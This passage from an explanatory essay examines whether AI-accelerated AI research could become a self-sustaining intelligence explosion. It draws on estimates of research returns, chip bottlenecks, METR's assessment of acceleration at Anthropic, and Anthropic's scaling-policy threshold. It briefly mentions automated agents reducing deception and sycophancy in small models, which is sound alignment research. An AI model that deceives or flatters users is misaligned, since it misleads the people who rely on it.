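| Tenth | 512 years | 12 months | 16 days |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 41 months |

The dividing line for r is 1, as it is for k. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, but AI systems with r below 1 keep improving, at a falling rate. If r were 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. A software explosion is therefore possible only if AI research is much more productive than research in general.

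### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of about 1.2, and assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

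Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about 18 months.

An r slightly above 1 can still mean a slow start. If the first doubling takes 12 months, all the doublings together take about 43 months at r = 1.9 but about nine years at r = 1.2. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If millions of AI researchers cut it from twelve months to one, the total at r = 1.2 would fall to about nine months.

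All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research and the number of chips was growing. Researchers have to infer from them what would happen if AI labour grew enormously and the number of chips didn't.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

AI researchers have to train models and compare them to find out whether an idea works. These experiments use the same scarce chips that a developer needs for everything else.

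Suppose the speed of research is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so that both matter equally. A hundred times as many AI researchers with the same chips would then do only ten times as much research. Each doubling of performance would speed up research by a factor of √2 instead of 2, so each doubling would take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. If Ho and Whitfill's estimates describe labour and computing power growing together, even the highest is slightly below 2. At r = 1.9, each doubling takes 2% longer than the one before, and at r = 1.2 it takes 26% longer.

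Chips could also limit the speedup. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 0.5 and spending on the two is equal, an unlimited supply of AI researchers without more chips would only double the speed of research.

Better software could relieve the shortage of computing power by reducing how much each experiment needs. How much this helps depends largely on how big a useful experiment has to be. If a small model is enough to test an idea, a lab whose software becomes ten times as efficient can run ten times as many tests. But if an experiment must use at least 1% as much computing power as the largest training run to be informative, a lab that splits its chips equally between experiments and that run can complete at most 100 such experiments in the time the run takes, however efficient its software becomes.

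Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they have to. Researchers already predict the results of some large runs from very small ones. But some methods may work only in large models, and no number of small tests would find them.

### How long one trip around the loop takes

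Besides chips, the time it takes to train a new model could slow the loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the *generation time* and argues that recent models of such explosions have neglected it.

Suppose a new AI system always takes three months to build. In two years there will be eight generations. Even if each improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before, performance after eight generations is still finite. Now suppose each generation adds only a fixed amount to performance, but takes half as long to build as the last, so the time falls from three months to six weeks to three weeks. Infinitely many generations would then fit into six months, and performance would become infinite. Growth towards infinity by a fixed date therefore requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, which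 no real process can do forever. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time stops shrinking.

The usual equation for the loop, dA/dt = cA^p, leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity by a fixed date. Here A is capability, and c and p are constants. (In the model above, p equals 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 gives a p of 1.5.) When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite by a fixed date, so the equation makes anything in between seem impossible.

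Ord points out that this results from raising A to a power. If dA/dt = A log A instead, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. The number of digits grows exponentially, so A might go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next, and to 100 million in the year after that. The difference between this and hyperbolic growth would hardly matter to anyone living through those three years. It matters more for forecasts, because a model that can only produce exponential growth or infinity at a fixed date may give too much weight to infinity.

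Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would also shorten the runs. Nobody knows how much time either approach can save.

### Why AI must become both cheaper and more capable

The simplest models treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can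 do.

The table shows research output under Tadepalli's formula, scaled so that human researchers alone produce 1. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the paper's value.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Output if AI labour is 10 times human labour | Output if AI labour is 1,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 |

In the first row, a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds little, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. In the first column of results, raising the share of tasks AI does from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Large gains require increases in both AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do, so the slower of the two determines whether the loop can sustain itself.

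Tadepalli estimates returns to research separately for capability and efficiency. The capability estimate, which draws on the growth of METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, progress exploded 49% of the time, and efficiency had the lower returns 80% of the time.

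The rate of efficiency progress affects the results of these simulations more than any other factor. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The 49% is therefore the probability that AI labour can replace human labour well enough, and other shortages could still stop the loop.

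The falling price of AI is one public sign of efficiency progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this drop, because the price of computing falls far more slowly.

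A 13-fold fall in price each year means that the price halves about 3.7 times a year. If better software caused the whole fall, and cumulative research effort doubled twice a year, r would be nearly 1.9. But prices also fall when companies accept lower profits, and small models can learn to pass a known test by copying larger ones. A cheap model that matches an older model's test score may also be worse at research. The fall in prices makes very slow efficiency progress unlikely, but it doesn't show that r is above 1.

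### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI research inside a company. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staff numbers, computing power, AI use and the scores of released and unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models.

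METR compared the progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025 with their progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On its main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

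The result depends on which models are in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. With only public models, someone could argue for that view. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) When METR included models from all developers, however, the speed-up fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

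Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the effects are additive, Anthropic without AI assistance would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

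Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could say that its conclusions relied on hidden evidence, but not what that evidence was. It also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration, and for its finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop further acceleration over the next year.

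### What the doubling says about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would require an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root formula, tripling the speed of research requires nine times as much labour.

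Ideas also run out faster when researchers find them faster, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the necessary speed-up at 10 times, as if every researcher had ten days to work in each day. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. People who can get code with almost no effort will also ask for a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth writing before.

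Another possible explanation for the faster progress is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second doubling on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

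This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR itself thinks that AI wasn't the main cause at first. METR disagrees with nostalgebraist about why the fast pace has continued, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic's pace should level off in 2027 if reasoning training brought a one-time gain, but rise again if AI is now the main cause.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research that AI can cross in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions.

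1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice as much progress per year, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to accelerate further.

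*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its planned sale of shares. In one version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two November statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

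It makes sense for a safety rule to include expectations, because benchmark scores reflect past research, and a company that waits for them will notice an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic admits that it has already noticed one acceleration late. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much it expects progress to speed up. It also removed the forecasts, among other things, from METR's assessment.

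Past data don't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks models have crossed it since then.

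### Good at solving problems, poor at choosing them

Automated research works best when the AI system can test whether it has succeeded. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues showed this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. At Anthropic, they had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

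Researchers also have to decide which problems and ideas are worth the effort. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least as well as that model about 4% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to have improved along with other abilities.

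*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who are sometimes wrong about which research will succeed. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI was better than people at predicting which ideas would work. AI may be able to learn good judgement about research that produces results quickly, but lack it about research that takes years.

Poor judgement about which ideas to test would slow AI research more if chips are scarce. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a lab has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. If it picks them at random, it will find about ten good ones, whether its AI systems have proposed a thousand ideas or a million. If it could recognise half the bad ideas in advance and skip them, it would find about 18. When a lab can't test all the ideas it has, choosing better ones speeds up research more than generating more of them.

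### Whether a doubled pace points to an explosion

In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a k of 0.5 would double the pace of progress, but that is only halfway to 1, where the reaction sustains itself. The pace rises steeply as k gets closer to 1. At 0.75, progress would be four times as fast as without the loop, and at 0.9, ten times. The share of Anthropic's work that AI completes with little supervision is rising fast, so k is probably rising too, and the important question is whether it will stop below 1.

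Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the doubling strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because AI is already better at it than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which depends on three links in the loop.

The first link is how much additional research labour a better AI system provides, and Davidson now thinks this is much more than he had believed. The second is how much that labour speeds up research as a whole. The pace of progress has already doubled without a matching speed-up in the growth of computing power, which counts against the most pessimistic views of the chip shortage. For instance, if unlimited labour could only double the speed of research, Cotra's threefold speed-up in algorithms would have been impossible. But the shortage could plausibly still begin to matter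 later. The third link is how much progress additional research produces, and Davidson has become slightly more optimistic about this. Overall, he thinks the evidence "still could go either way".

Cotra is more worried, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is the main point in dispute. The 2024 speed-up did not, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index then rose at a faster but roughly steady rate. A single doubling can therefore be the start of an explosion or a shift to a faster steady pace, and the two look the same at first.

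A second doubling of the pace would be much better evidence, especially if it took less time than the first and computing power was still growing at its old rate. At r = 2, the pace doubles each time performance quadruples. At r = 1, the pace stays constant, however impressive each new model is. Even if r is below 1, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

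### New abilities or faster gains

Most models of AI speeding up AI research measure how cheaply AI can do research that people can already do. An explosion in these models is an enormous number of researchers at about the human level, without a qualitative leap. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He thinks the existing models may set a lower limit, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful than becoming cheaper.

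In Tadepalli's model, AI gains new abilities, but only ones that people already have. The model's measure of capability stops at 100% of the tasks in human research. A developer could also copy such a system, but that is because it is software, not because of the loop.

The loop could still produce a leap indirectly, by bringing a discovery forward. Suppose human researchers would need twenty years to find a reliable way for AI systems to keep learning from experience and to share what they learn among millions of copies. AI researchers working ten times as fast would find it in two years, but only if such a method exists and every step of the research leading to it can speed up equally. The size of the leap would still depend on what there is to discover.

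The evidence so far mostly shows faster gains on tasks with clear answers. AI systems can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming and learn from which attempts succeed. Biology and other experimental sciences give slower and less reliable feedback, so Chan and colleagues expect AI to depend more on real-world experiments there. A self-improvement loop limited to work that can be checked could make AI far better than people at programming, including programming AI, while it improved much more slowly at choosing research directions. Whether that would be enough for a leap depends on how many of the remaining discoveries an AI system could make by trying many ideas and checking the results.
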